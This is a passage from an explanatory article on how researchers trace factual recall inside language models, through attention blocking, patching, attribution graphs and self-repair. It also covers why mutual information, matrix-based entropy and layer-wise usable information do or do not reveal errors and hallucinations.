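They compared the results with a circuit that earlier researchers had found by patching in GPT-2 small. In the task, a sentence introduces Mary and John at a store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". Patching had already found most of the heads in the routes. The routes also contained several heads that were active on nearly every prompt, including the contrasting ones with three different names, so the function of those heads is general rather than specific to picking out "Mary". *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both methods to study multilingual models, describes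 the same trade-off, in which tracing routes requires no matched pairs of prompts but tends to include more generic components.

That follows from the definition of importance, which measures how much a vector contributes to the next sum up, whether or not its content has anything to do with the answer. The third vector in the example above shows another limitation. It changes the sum but gets an importance of 0 because it points the other way. A head that erases content could therefore be missing from the routes, which matters if an error comes from the erasing. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it cannot explain why a head attended to one word and not another.

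### Attention blocking

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on the attention connection between two positions by cutting that connection. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, did this by extending the mask that already hides later words. They set the connection's score to minus infinity before the softmax in every head of a layer, which makes its attention weight zero. The remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1. They then measured the relative change in the probability of the model's answer, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 counts as a drop of 60 per cent.

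One prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, the other words express the relation, and the model predicts the answer at the last word, "by". The researchers used about 1,200 such prompts each for GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 28, and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly.

Blocking a single layer isn't enough, because the content may already have crossed in an earlier one. The researchers therefore blocked windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. The results had two peaks:

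- Stopping the last position from reading the subject lowered the probability by up to 60 per cent, in the middle and upper layers.
- Stopping it from reading the other words lowered the probability by 35 to 45 per cent, in earlier layers.

They also blocked all but one of the subject's words. When they left only the last word unblocked ("Music" in the example), the prediction usually stayed the same. When they left only a different word, its probability typically fell by 50 to 100 per cent. Only the last word's position can receive information from the whole name.

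In GPT-like models, blocking attention to the first position in the text does a lot of damage whatever word is there, so part of these drops is unrelated to facts. When Geva and colleagues left the first position readable, the largest drop for the subject shrank from 60 to 40 per cent. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop for the other words shrank from about 20 per cent to less than 5. Both peaks remained, but the original percentages overstate how much the answer depends on these two connections. A wider window also makes the drops larger, so percentages from studies that use different windows are not comparable.

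### Three steps from "Beats Music" to "Apple"

Blocking shows when the last position depends on the subject, but not what information it receives from the subject. Geva and colleagues combined blocking with other experiments to develop a three-step account of correct recall.

In the first step, the early layers enrich the subject by adding related content to its hidden state. Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to read the hidden states at the last word of each subject, took the top 50 tokens, and measured the share that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to almost 50 per cent. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at that position reduced the share by about 88 per cent on average, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30 per cent. In GPT-2, one MLP component that contributes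 strongly at "Beats Music" promotes words such as "Technologies", "Apple" and "iPod". The researchers acknowledge that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, but the share kept rising in the last few layers, where the lens works better.

In the second step, the relation reaches the last position. For this prompt, gradients show that "owned" matters only in the first few layers. By then, its content seems to have moved to "by".

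In the third step, the last position extracts the attribute from the enriched subject. The researchers multiplied the output of each attention module at the last position by the embedding matrix, which also serves as the unembedding in GPT-2, and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. It was in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of the prompts, compared with 31.3 per cent for the MLPs. Blocking the subject reduced the rate for attention to 30.2 per cent, and blocking the other words reduced it to 31.5 per cent, so extraction usually needs both.

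The heads do more than copy the answer from the subject's position. Just before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average at that position, out of a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, but it ranked first in the attention output. Extraction also depended on enrichment. When the researchers gave the attention modules an early, unenriched version of the subject's hidden states, the extraction rate fell by up to half. Some of the stored facts appear to be in the heads' own weights. In 30 per cent of the extraction events in GPT-2, at least one head had weights that linked a word of the subject to the answer. For example, one head links "iPod" to "Apple".

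Later papers sometimes describe the last two steps differently. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), attention in the middle layers carries information about the subject to the last position, and the upper layers then extract the attribute that the question asks for. In the original account, attention heads extract the attribute as they carry it. The difference matters for locating errors. If the heads select the attribute, a wrong answer could mean that the right one never reached the last position, whereas if later layers select it, the right one could have arrived and those layers selected another. The jump from about 1,000th to first favours the original account, at least for the two-thirds of prompts where it applies. For the other third, the experiment doesn't show which component selected the attribute.

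The account may also depend on the model. Cheang and colleagues intervened on Llama-3-8B at the subject, the connection and the last position, and found that all three mattered for correct answers. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLPs play the key role in GPT-type models, while factual associations are concentrated more in attention in Qwen-based models. Geva and colleagues excluded wrong answers, so their three steps describe only successful recall, and separate experiments are needed to show how the steps fail.

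### Patching

Patching changes what a hidden state contains but leaves the connections intact, unlike blocking, which removes a connection completely. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", and saves the hidden states from the first run. The researcher then reruns the Italy prompt, replacing the hidden state at "Italy" after layer 10 with the saved one from "France". The remaining layers recompute, and the researcher checks whether the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

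One common measure is the difference d between the scores of the two answers, here Paris minus Rome:

effect = (d patched − d Italy) / (d France − d Italy)

If d is 5 in the France run, −5 in the Italy run and 3 after patching, then patching has moved d by 8 of the 10 points between the two runs, an effect of 0.8. Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of where patching the hidden state can switch the answer. Each cell of the map takes one run of the model, so 32 layers and 10 positions take 320 runs, and testing each of 32 heads per layer separately would take more than 10,000. Causal tracing, a well-known variant, adds noise to the subject and then restores single hidden states.

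Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can find. France and Italy are both countries, so patching a component that only represents "this is a country" would have no effect, although the answer may depend on that component.

Ferrando and Voita think this makes patching fragile. In their example, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. Earlier researchers had used prompts with "01" as the contrast. In the information flow routes, the heads that handle "greater than" are just as important with "01" as with the original prompts, because the model still has to avoid "00". They become less important when the contrast is "00".

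The two results are consistent, because the earlier researchers found those heads by patching with "01". A head can contribute equally in both runs and still write different content, such as "above 41" in one and "above 01" in the other. Patching detects that difference in content, while the routes are based on the size of the contribution. Ferrando and Voita are right that results depend on which prompts are contrasted, so a map from one pair of prompts should not count as *the* circuit for a task.

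Patching may also put the model in a state that no real text would produce. The France hidden state is inserted into a run where every other position after "Italy" has already received information about Italy in the lower layers. If the answer changes to something other than Paris or Rome, the mixture itself could be the cause.

### Attribution graphs

Patching whole hidden states shows where content is, but each hidden state holds many concepts at once. Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, try to trace individual concepts. They depend on a transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label the features by looking at the texts that activate them.

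For one prompt, the researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders and hold the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. This lets them calculate how much each active feature adds to each later feature and to the score of the answer. They then delete the weak connections and group similar features. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, was given a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the resulting graph had a route from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin", along with a more direct one from "Dallas" to "Austin".

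The graph describes the substitute model, which only approximates the original. An extra term makes up the difference between each transcoder's output and the real MLP's, and nobody knows what that term contains. The graph also treats the attention weights as fixed. In the third step of recall, the relation helps determine which content the heads pick up from the subject. If the model retrieves the wrong attribute because a head attended to the wrong place, the graph doesn't explain why the head attended there. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) tries to explain GPT-2's attention weights in terms of features by training separate transcoders for the queries and keys.

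How far an attribution graph can be trusted depends on the interventions used to test it. Anthropic's researchers treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it in the original model. In the Dallas example, they replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, but it doesn't show that the graph included every route from question to answer.

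### Redundancy and self-repair

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) traced how facts reach the answer through single neurons, the hidden units of the MLPs. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so they could read that vector with the Jacobian lens and then switch the neuron off. They found that facts travel along several paths, and that many neurons usually have to change before the model gets a fact wrong. The neurons on these paths generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so the paths are readable even though no single path holds the fact.

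Shone and Dunlap also found that one neuron can contribute to several facts. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching it off would be a poor test of whether the model stores either fact, because the neuron supplies a name that many facts share, and other neurons may supply the same name.

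Redundancy makes single interventions misleading. Suppose three routes each add 4 to the score of "Apple", for a total of 12, while "Google" has a score of 7. Blocking any one route leaves "Apple" ahead by 8 to 7, so greedy decoding gives the same answer. A researcher who tests the routes one at a time could conclude that none of them matters. Blocking two puts "Google" ahead by 7 to 4. Probabilities are more sensitive than answers. If these were the only two words, the probability of "Apple" would fall from 99 to 73 per cent after the first block and to 5 per cent after the second.

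The direction of a patch matters for the same reason. If either of two routes is enough to produce "Paris", patching one of them into the Italy run can change the answer to "Paris", while removing one from the France run changes nothing. If the model needs both routes, patching one into the Italy run changes nothing, while removing one from the France run can change the answer. Geva and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where blocking the relation words in a single layer had no clear effect, and they had to block them across a wider window of layers to see that the model needed them.

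Self-repair is a different problem because it starts only when someone intervenes. When researchers remove one component, later components read a changed residual stream and may write something different, which can partly make up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect in 2023. Suppose a head adds 4 to the score of "Apple", and after its removal a later head adds 3 more than it normally would. The score then falls by only 1, which is the removed head's total effect. If researchers instead hold all later components at their normal values, the score falls by 4, which is the head's direct effect. The direct effect measures what the head contributes in a normal run. The total effect also includes the later head's compensation, so a study that reports only the total effect can make an important head look useless.

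Some late components normally lower the score of whichever word is leading, and they lower it less when that score is weaker. Self-repair can therefore occur without a backup component that activates only after a failure.

One result suggests that recall is less widely spread. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) counts the components (single MLP neurons or single channels of an attention head) behind individual predictions in a model the size of GPT-2 small. Adding up contributions by absolute size gives thousands of components or more, because a large share of them push against the predicted word and cancel out. Counting the net contribution gives far fewer. On average, 53 components carried 90 per cent of a prediction, and removing 13 of them changed the answer. Eight were enough to produce the original answer when Oskin set all the others at that position to zero.

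These small numbers are compatible with redundancy. Oskin removed components only at the position of the prediction, so the eight remaining components could still draw on everything the model had computed at earlier positions, including the enriched subject. Oskin also required only that the top word stay the same. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, set a stricter condition, that the model's average loss on ordinary text rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Meeting it took about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 286,000 in the largest. A claim that a prediction depends on "few" or "many" components therefore means little unless it states the condition the remaining components had to meet.

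Interventions also need a control, since removing enough of any model will change its answers. Oskin compared removing the 13 necessary components with removing 13 random ones, which did not change the answer. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that causal analyses can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan software found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. A more basic control is therefore to repeat the blocking or patching on an untrained copy of the model. If this finds an equally convincing route, the route is not evidence of how the trained model recalls a fact.

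## Can the information in a layer be measured in bits?

Blocking and patching show whether a route affects the answer, but not how much information it carries. Information theory seems to offer a way to measure that amount in bits. If researchers could count the bits each layer holds about a question, an error might show up as a layer where the count drops. Throughout this section, "information" has its statistical meaning.

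Mutual information is the obvious measure, but in theory it is the same for every layer of a transformer. Most published curves that rise or fall with depth measure something else, usually how the hidden states are spread out.

### Mutual information and the data processing inequality

The mutual information between two variables X and T is

I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X | T)

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, and H(X | T) is the average entropy that remains once T is known. Suppose X is France, Italy, Japan or India with equal probability, so H(X) is 2 bits. If T gives only the continent, two countries remain possible, which leaves 1 bit of entropy. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit. Recoding T reversibly, for example by writing 0 and 1 for the two continents, does not change the mutual information.

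The data processing inequality applies when T₂ is computed from T₁ alone:

I(X; T₁) ≥ I(X; T₂)

Processing can lose information about X but cannot create it. If T₁ contains only the continent, no calculation on T₁ will recover the country. For this to hold in a transformer, T₁ and T₂ must be whole layers, meaning the hidden states at all positions together. Information about X at a single position can increase, because attention brings in content from other positions.

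The inequality also applies to the right answer, so no layer can hold more information about "Paris" than the prompt "The capital of France is" does. The prompt already holds all of it, since anyone with an atlas could work out the answer. Mutual information doesn't account for the computation needed to get from one variable to the other, so it doesn't measure how much a model has worked out.

### Why every layer keeps the whole prompt

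A trained transformer is deterministic until a program samples a word, so the same prompt X always gives the same hidden states T. H(T | X) is therefore 0, so I(X; T) equals H(T). If different prompts also give different hidden states, T identifies the prompt, and I(X; T) equals H(X) at every layer.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that this condition almost always holds. ("Injective" means that no two inputs share an output.) They consider the squared distance between two prompts' final hidden states at the last position, which is a very smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights have probability 0 of landing on it. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different final hidden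 states, for example with a head that attends almost entirely to the first word where the prompts differ. They then prove that no finite number of training steps can move the weights onto the thin set.

The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 words, the number of possible prompts exceeds this limit when prompts are longer than about 3,900 words, so some long prompts must share the same last hidden state.

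Experiments suggest that such collisions rarely matter. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs per layer, and found no two identical in any model they tested. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the hidden states of GPT-2 small without error. Their algorithm goes left to right, trying tokens at each position until the computed hidden state matches the observed one. It needs the hidden states at every position, not only the last.

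They conclude that missing information is not why a probe fails. This is correct for information about the prompt, but if every layer keeps all of that information, mutual information is useless for comparing layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. Both pairs count as perfectly distinct when measuring mutual information, although a later layer may be unable to use a difference of 0.001. Usable information deals with this by restricting the predictors. A model that wrongly answers "Lyon" has still kept the whole prompt, so a loss of mutual information cannot explain the error.

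### The dispute over compression

If the true value is constant, the changes in published curves need an explanation. In the best-known case, *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks, with at most 12 neurons per layer, to give yes-or-no answers to 4,096 possible inputs. They divided each neuron's output range into 30 equal bins and treated all outputs in a bin as identical. Early in training, the layers gained information about the right answer, and for most of the rest they lost information about the input. The researchers called this loss compression, attributed it to the randomness of the training procedure, and believed it was largely responsible for deep networks' ability to handle new data.

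A binned estimate of mutual information depends on bin width. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.11, 0.12, 0.85 and 0.97 for four equally likely inputs. All four outputs differ, so the true mutual information is 2 bits. Bins 0.5 wide give 1 bit, bins 0.1 wide give 1.5 bits, and bins 0.01 wide give 2 bits.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, found that compression depended mainly on the neurons' activation function. It appeared with tanh, but not with linear functions or functions that flatten out on one side only. Tanh flattens out at both −1 and 1, so outputs pile up at the two ends during training. They also reproduced the original curves with a training method that uses all the data at every step, which removes the supposed source of randomness.

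*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the binned curves had been measuring clustering. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, the true mutual information is 12 bits throughout training, and the curves approached that constant as the bins got smaller. During training, inputs with the same answer moved closer together, so more of them fell into the same bin. Schwartz-Ziv's own doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), credits this work with clarifying the geometry behind compression.

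Goldfeld and colleagues also added random noise to every neuron, which made nearby outputs hard to tell apart, so that information could actually be lost. The tanh network did compress with this noise. When the researchers constrained its weights, compression almost disappeared, yet accuracy on new data was 98 per cent, compared with 97 per cent before. Compression was therefore not necessary for good performance, at least on this task. The method doesn't scale to language models, because the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Even for this tiny network, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples. The researchers used 4 million after checking that adding more didn't change the estimates.

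Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided bins and noise by studying neurons that output only 0 or 1, so different inputs can produce exactly the same pattern. They used the plug-in estimator, which counts how often each pattern occurs and uses these frequencies in the entropy formula. But N samples can contain at most N different patterns, so the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N. Twenty independent neurons that each output 1 half the time have an entropy of 20 bits, but the estimate from 1,000 samples can be at most 9.97 bits. In a test with 1,000 samples, the estimates were already too low at seven or eight neurons.

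Nothnagel and Geiger restricted their analysis almost entirely to layers small enough to measure. They trained 375 networks and found that compression was common, but its relation to accuracy on new data was inconsistent. The rank correlation between a layer's information about the input and the network's accuracy was −0.76 in one type of network, where more compressed networks did better, and 0.86 in another, where they did worse. This inconsistency makes sense because information about the input falls whether a layer loses irrelevant detail or detail the task requires. Even if layers in a language model did lose information about the prompt, the size of the loss would not show whether it caused an error.

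### Estimators for larger networks

In a transformer, each new prompt would normally produce a different pattern of thousands of numbers at every layer. The plug-in estimator would therefore return log₂ N bits at every layer, a value that depends only on N, the number of prompts the researcher used.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, got round this by using a clustering algorithm to sort hidden states into 10,000 groups by distance. The hidden states came from 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens. They estimated the mutual information between a hidden state's group and the word at its position. In a model trained to predict the next word, this value fell from layer to layer, while the information about the next word rose. In a model trained to fill in masked words, information about the current word fell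 and then recovered in the top two layers. This recovery is consistent with the data processing inequality because the measurement covers a single position, which can receive information from others.

The group number is a coarse summary of the hidden state. A falling curve means that hidden states with the same current word no longer lie close together, but they can still contain the word. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every word from deep layers of GPT-2. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is difficult to estimate from samples in many dimensions, and they used other methods for the rest of their analysis.

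Variational estimators do without groups. They train a second network f to give high scores to true pairs, such as a prompt and its own hidden state, and low scores to randomly matched pairs. For any f,

I(X; T) ≥ (average of f over true pairs) − ln(average of e^f over random pairs)

so training f to make the right-hand side as large as possible brings it closer to the true value. (The natural logarithm gives the result in nats; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.) The weak point is the second average. It depends heavily on rare random pairs with very high scores, and most batches of samples contain none.

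Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, calculated how bad this gets. For a closely related estimator with the best possible f and n samples,

variance ≥ (e^I − 1) / n

where I is the true value in nats. If the true value is 20 bits and n is 1,000, the standard deviation is at least 47 bits, more than twice the quantity being measured. Another type, the contrastive estimator, varies less but can never exceed the logarithm of the batch size. With 1,000 samples that is about 10 bits, the same ceiling as for the plug-in estimator.

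Song and Ermon also checked whether estimators satisfy three basic properties of mutual information. The estimate should be zero for independent variables, should not rise after processing, and should double for two independent copies of the same data. On images, none of the estimators they considered passed all three tests. Failing the processing test is particularly serious here because the estimate could show a gain in information between two layers where none is possible.

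### Matrix-based entropy

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used a measure that needs neither bins nor a second network. It treats the hidden states of one prompt at one layer as a set of vectors and measures how evenly they spread over different directions. The vectors form the rows of a matrix Z, and K = ZZᵀ is the table of all their dot products. The eigenvalues of K give the amount of the vectors' total squared length that lies along each of several perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the matrix-based entropy is

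S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

This is the version that Skean and colleagues mostly use, from a larger family of entropies. Two vectors are enough to show how it behaves:

| Two vectors | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular, equal length | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit |
| At 60 degrees, equal length | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.81 bits |
| Parallel | 1 and 0 | 0 bits |
| Opposite | 1 and 0 | 0 bits |
| Perpendicular, one ten times as long | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 bits |

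The last two rows are less intuitive. Opposite vectors have zero entropy because they lie along a single line. Longer vectors count for more, so one very long hidden state can lower the entropy of a whole layer, even if all the others are well spread out.

Both effects depend on using dot products. Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2019), in *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy*, based K on distances between vectors instead, so opposite vectors that are far enough apart count as different. They used this version to examine the compression dispute in image networks and saw compression mainly on the training data.

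Skean and colleagues connect their measure to mutual information through the inequality I(X; Z) ≤ H(Z), treating the matrix-based entropy of a dataset as a counterpart of H(Z). But H(Z) is ordinary entropy, which is the same at every layer if different prompts give different hidden states. For example, if a hidden state is equally likely to be a vector or its double, the ordinary entropy is 1 bit, while the matrix-based entropy is 0. Both are measured in bits, but a fall in matrix-based entropy doesn't mean that a layer has lost information about the prompt.

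### The dip in the middle layers

In the small model Pythia-410M, Skean and colleagues found that the entropy within a prompt falls in the middle layers and rises again towards the last ones. The dip deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger Pythia models. BERT, which reads the words on both sides of each position, kept a high entropy throughout. An image model trained to predict the next patch of a picture also showed the dip, and the researchers conclude that left-to-right prediction causes it. That can't be the full explanation, because Mamba, a state-space model that also predicts the next word, had a much flatter curve.

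They then used the hidden states of each layer as summaries of whole texts in 32 tasks, such as classifying texts, grouping them by topic and judging whether two sentences are similar. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 per cent, and the best layer was often near the middle. Across the layers of Pythia-410M, lower entropy correlated strongly with better task performance.

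This is weak evidence that low entropy makes a layer useful. Any two quantities that change direction around the middle of a model will correlate across its layers. BERT's intermediate layers also beat its last one, even though its entropy hardly dipped. Elsewhere in the paper, a Qwen model trained further on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning had higher entropy than the original, which the researchers interpret as a sign that it keeps more context for reasoning. If both a fall and a rise can count as an improvement, entropy alone doesn't show which layer is better.

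The shape of the curve also varies between models. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (Goel, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) measured the same entropy in two newer models. In Qwen3-4B it started high, fell, and then rose to a peak at layer 28 of 36, though it differed greatly from prompt to prompt, especially in the first and last layers. In Llama-3.1-8B it dropped sharply right after the first layer and then rose to a peak around layer 27 of 32. Goel and colleagues used these curves to choose which layers to pass to a small model that drafts words for the large one to check. For Qwen3-4B, their choice raised the average number of accepted words by about 2 per cent over the usual three layers. They did not use the entropy to judge whether the text was true.

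The dip disappears under another definition of entropy. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, trained a network to convert hidden states into strings of zeros and ones and calculated the entropy of those strings. They compared hidden states at the same position in 262,144 different texts, rather than at different positions in one text. In Llama 3.2-1B, this entropy increased with depth. On a sentiment task, giving the model more worked examples improved its accuracy but lowered the entropy. Researchers who say that the middle layers "compress information" therefore need to specify which vectors they compared and how.

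### Why spread does not measure truth

The formula for matrix-based entropy does not include the right answer. When Skean and colleagues replaced words in a prompt with random ones, the entropy in the early layers rose, so by this measure a string of random words contains more information than a sensible sentence. When they repeated words, the entropy in the middle layers fell.

The formula also ignores which directions the vectors point in. Rotating all the hidden states of a layer leaves every dot product unchanged, so the entropy stays the same. But the unembedding gives different scores to different directions, so a rotation that turned the direction for "Paris" into the direction for "Lyon" could change the model's answer from right to wrong. Wrong answers might still tend to have an unusual spread of hidden states, but researchers can establish that only by comparing the entropy of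 answers they have already marked as right or wrong.

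## What is layer-wise usable information, and does a shortage of it mark an error?

Mutual information is the same at every layer because it puts no limit on the computation used to extract it. Usable information is also a statistical measure, but it counts only what a limited set of predictors can extract, so it can differ between layers. Layer-wise usable information (LI) applies this idea to language models. The paper that introduced LI claims that models hallucinate when too little usable information passes between their layers.

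### Limiting the predictor

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor f takes an input X, or an empty input ∅, and returns probabilities for the thing to be predicted, Y. The entropy for this family is the lowest average surprisal that any of its predictors can reach, without the input and with it:

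H_V(Y) = min over f of the average of −log₂ f[∅](Y)

H_V(Y | X) = min over f of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y)

Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can increase usable information. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, each +1 or −1 at random, and Y is whether they are equal. The entries determine Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear classifier can do no better than give each answer a probability of 1/2, so the usable information is 0 bits. An MLP then writes the product of the two entries into a third one. The product is +1 exactly when the entries are equal, so a linear classifier can now predict Y almost perfectly. The usable information rises to 1 bit, and the mutual information stays the same.

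Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Decrypting it adds no mutual information, but it makes the message far more useful to any realistic predictor. They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, which is a little misleading, since that inequality concerns only mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets with usable information, gives a better description, which is that processing makes existing information more usable. A later layer can also rearrange content into a form that the predictors can't use. Usable information can therefore really rise and fall with depth.

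The family of predictors must meet a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If a predictor in the family gives certain probabilities for some input, the family must also contain a predictor that gives those same probabilities for every input, including the empty one. The best predictor without X is therefore still available when X is known, so knowing X can't make the best result worse, and usable information is never negative.

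Unlike mutual information, usable information also depends on direction, so I_V(X → Y) and I_V(Y → X) can be very different. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard.

Usable information has the practical advantage that researchers can estimate it. They can do so roughly by training a probe to minimise surprisal on one set of examples and testing it on another, with the probe's architecture as the family. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the estimation error. For simple enough families, the bound halves each time the number of samples quadruples. The variational estimators of mutual information that Song and Ermon examined have no such guarantee in practice.

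However, every value depends on the choice of V. In the example with two entries, a linear probe recovers nothing, although one more MLP could extract the answer. A low value at some layer therefore doesn't show that the rest of the model has lost the content.

### Usable information in a single example

To flag errors, a measure has to give a score for each question, not only an average for a dataset. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced a pointwise version, PVI, for an input x with the right label y:

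PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Here g and g′ are two copies of the same model. The researchers fine-tune g′ on inputs with their labels, and g on the same labels with every input replaced by an empty string, so g learns only how common each label is. They compare the probabilities the two copies give the right label on new examples. Suppose g gives "positive" a probability of 1/2 for any film review. If g′ gives "positive" a probability of almost 1 for a particular positive review, the PVI is about 1 bit. If g′ gives it 1/8, the PVI is 1 − 3 = −2 bits.

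Usable information is the average PVI over the whole distribution. It can't be negative, but the PVI of a single example can be. A negative value means the model would have done better on that example by ignoring the input, possibly because the label is wrong. In a dataset of grammar judgements, "Cynthia chewed." has a PVI of −3.5 bits because the dataset marks it as ungrammatical and the model disagrees. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring examples were indeed mislabelled.

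PVI is closely related to error. In three datasets, examples that a BERT model classified correctly had an average PVI 2.5 to 3 bits higher than those it got wrong, and predictions started to go wrong at around 0.5 bits in all three. This follows almost directly from the formula, since PVI rises with the probability of the right label and a classifier picks the label with the highest probability. But when the researchers trained models for too long, usable information fell to its lowest level while accuracy dropped only slightly, because the models became less certain of right answers well before they started to give wrong ones.

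PVI can't be used to flag errors in a deployed model, because computing it requires the right answer. LI doesn't require the right answer because it scores something else.

### How LI works

Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, measure how much a context, such as a passage of text, helps a model to predict the words of a question about it. They do this at every layer, with the logit lens and without any fine-tuning. For one context and one question, their algorithm works like this:

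1. Run the model on the question alone, with an empty string as the context. At each layer, use the logit lens to read the probability of every word of the question, given the words before it.
2. Run the model again with the context in front of the question, and read the same probabilities.
3. At each layer, convert both sets of probabilities to surprisals and average them over the question's words. This gives H(l) without context and H(l) with context, in bits per word.
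4. Subtract the second from the first to get the value for that layer, I(l).
5. Add up I(l) over all layers. The total is LI.

For a whole dataset, the method averages the totals. It runs the model twice per question and needs neither labels nor an answer from the model.

In an imaginary model with three layers, the numbers might look like this:

| Layer | Without context | With context | I(l) |
|---|---|---|---|
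| 1 | 4 bits | 6 bits | −2 |
| 2 | 3 bits | 4 bits | −1 |
| 3 | 2 bits | 1 bit | +1 |
| Sum (LI) | | | −2 |

At the last layer, which produces the model's actual predictions, the context provides 1 bit of usable information per word. LI is still −2 because the predictions read from the first two layers got worse when the context was present. A researcher who looked only at the last layer would conclude that the context helped the model, but one who used LI would classify this question as having an information deficiency.

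### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues studied the task of telling questions that a passage answers from questions that it doesn't. They used equal numbers of each from three datasets: CoQA and QuAC, which consist of conversations about a text, and CondaQA, which tests whether a reader understands negation. They tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Phi-3 with 3.8 billion and 14 billion, and took most of their main results from the smallest model.

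LI had a higher AUROC on all three datasets than the models' own answers, the probability a model gives to its answer being true, several kinds of entropy (including semantic entropy) and a version of PVI at the first and last layers. These results appear only in charts, without numbers.

Semantic entropy was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it detects answers that vary from sample to sample, and Kim and colleagues note that the models' answers varied little here. LI's lead therefore shows that it is better at recognising unanswerable questions, which semantic entropy was not designed to do. The comparison does not show which method is better at recognising false answers.

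They also varied the instructions. In one condition there were none. In another, an open-ended prompt told the model to answer or say that it didn't know, and in a third, a binary prompt asked only whether the question was answerable. Their illustration uses a children's story about a fish called Asta who finds a note in a bottle. The story gives the fish's name but doesn't say whether the characters were excited:

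| Instruction | Question | Model's answer | Last layer | LI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Name of the fish? | Right | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Binary | Were they excited? | Right | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Open-ended | Name of the fish? | Right | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Open-ended | Were they excited? | Wrong | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| None | Name of the fish? | Right | 1.2 | −6.8 |
| None | Were they excited? | Wrong | 0.2 | −7.7 |

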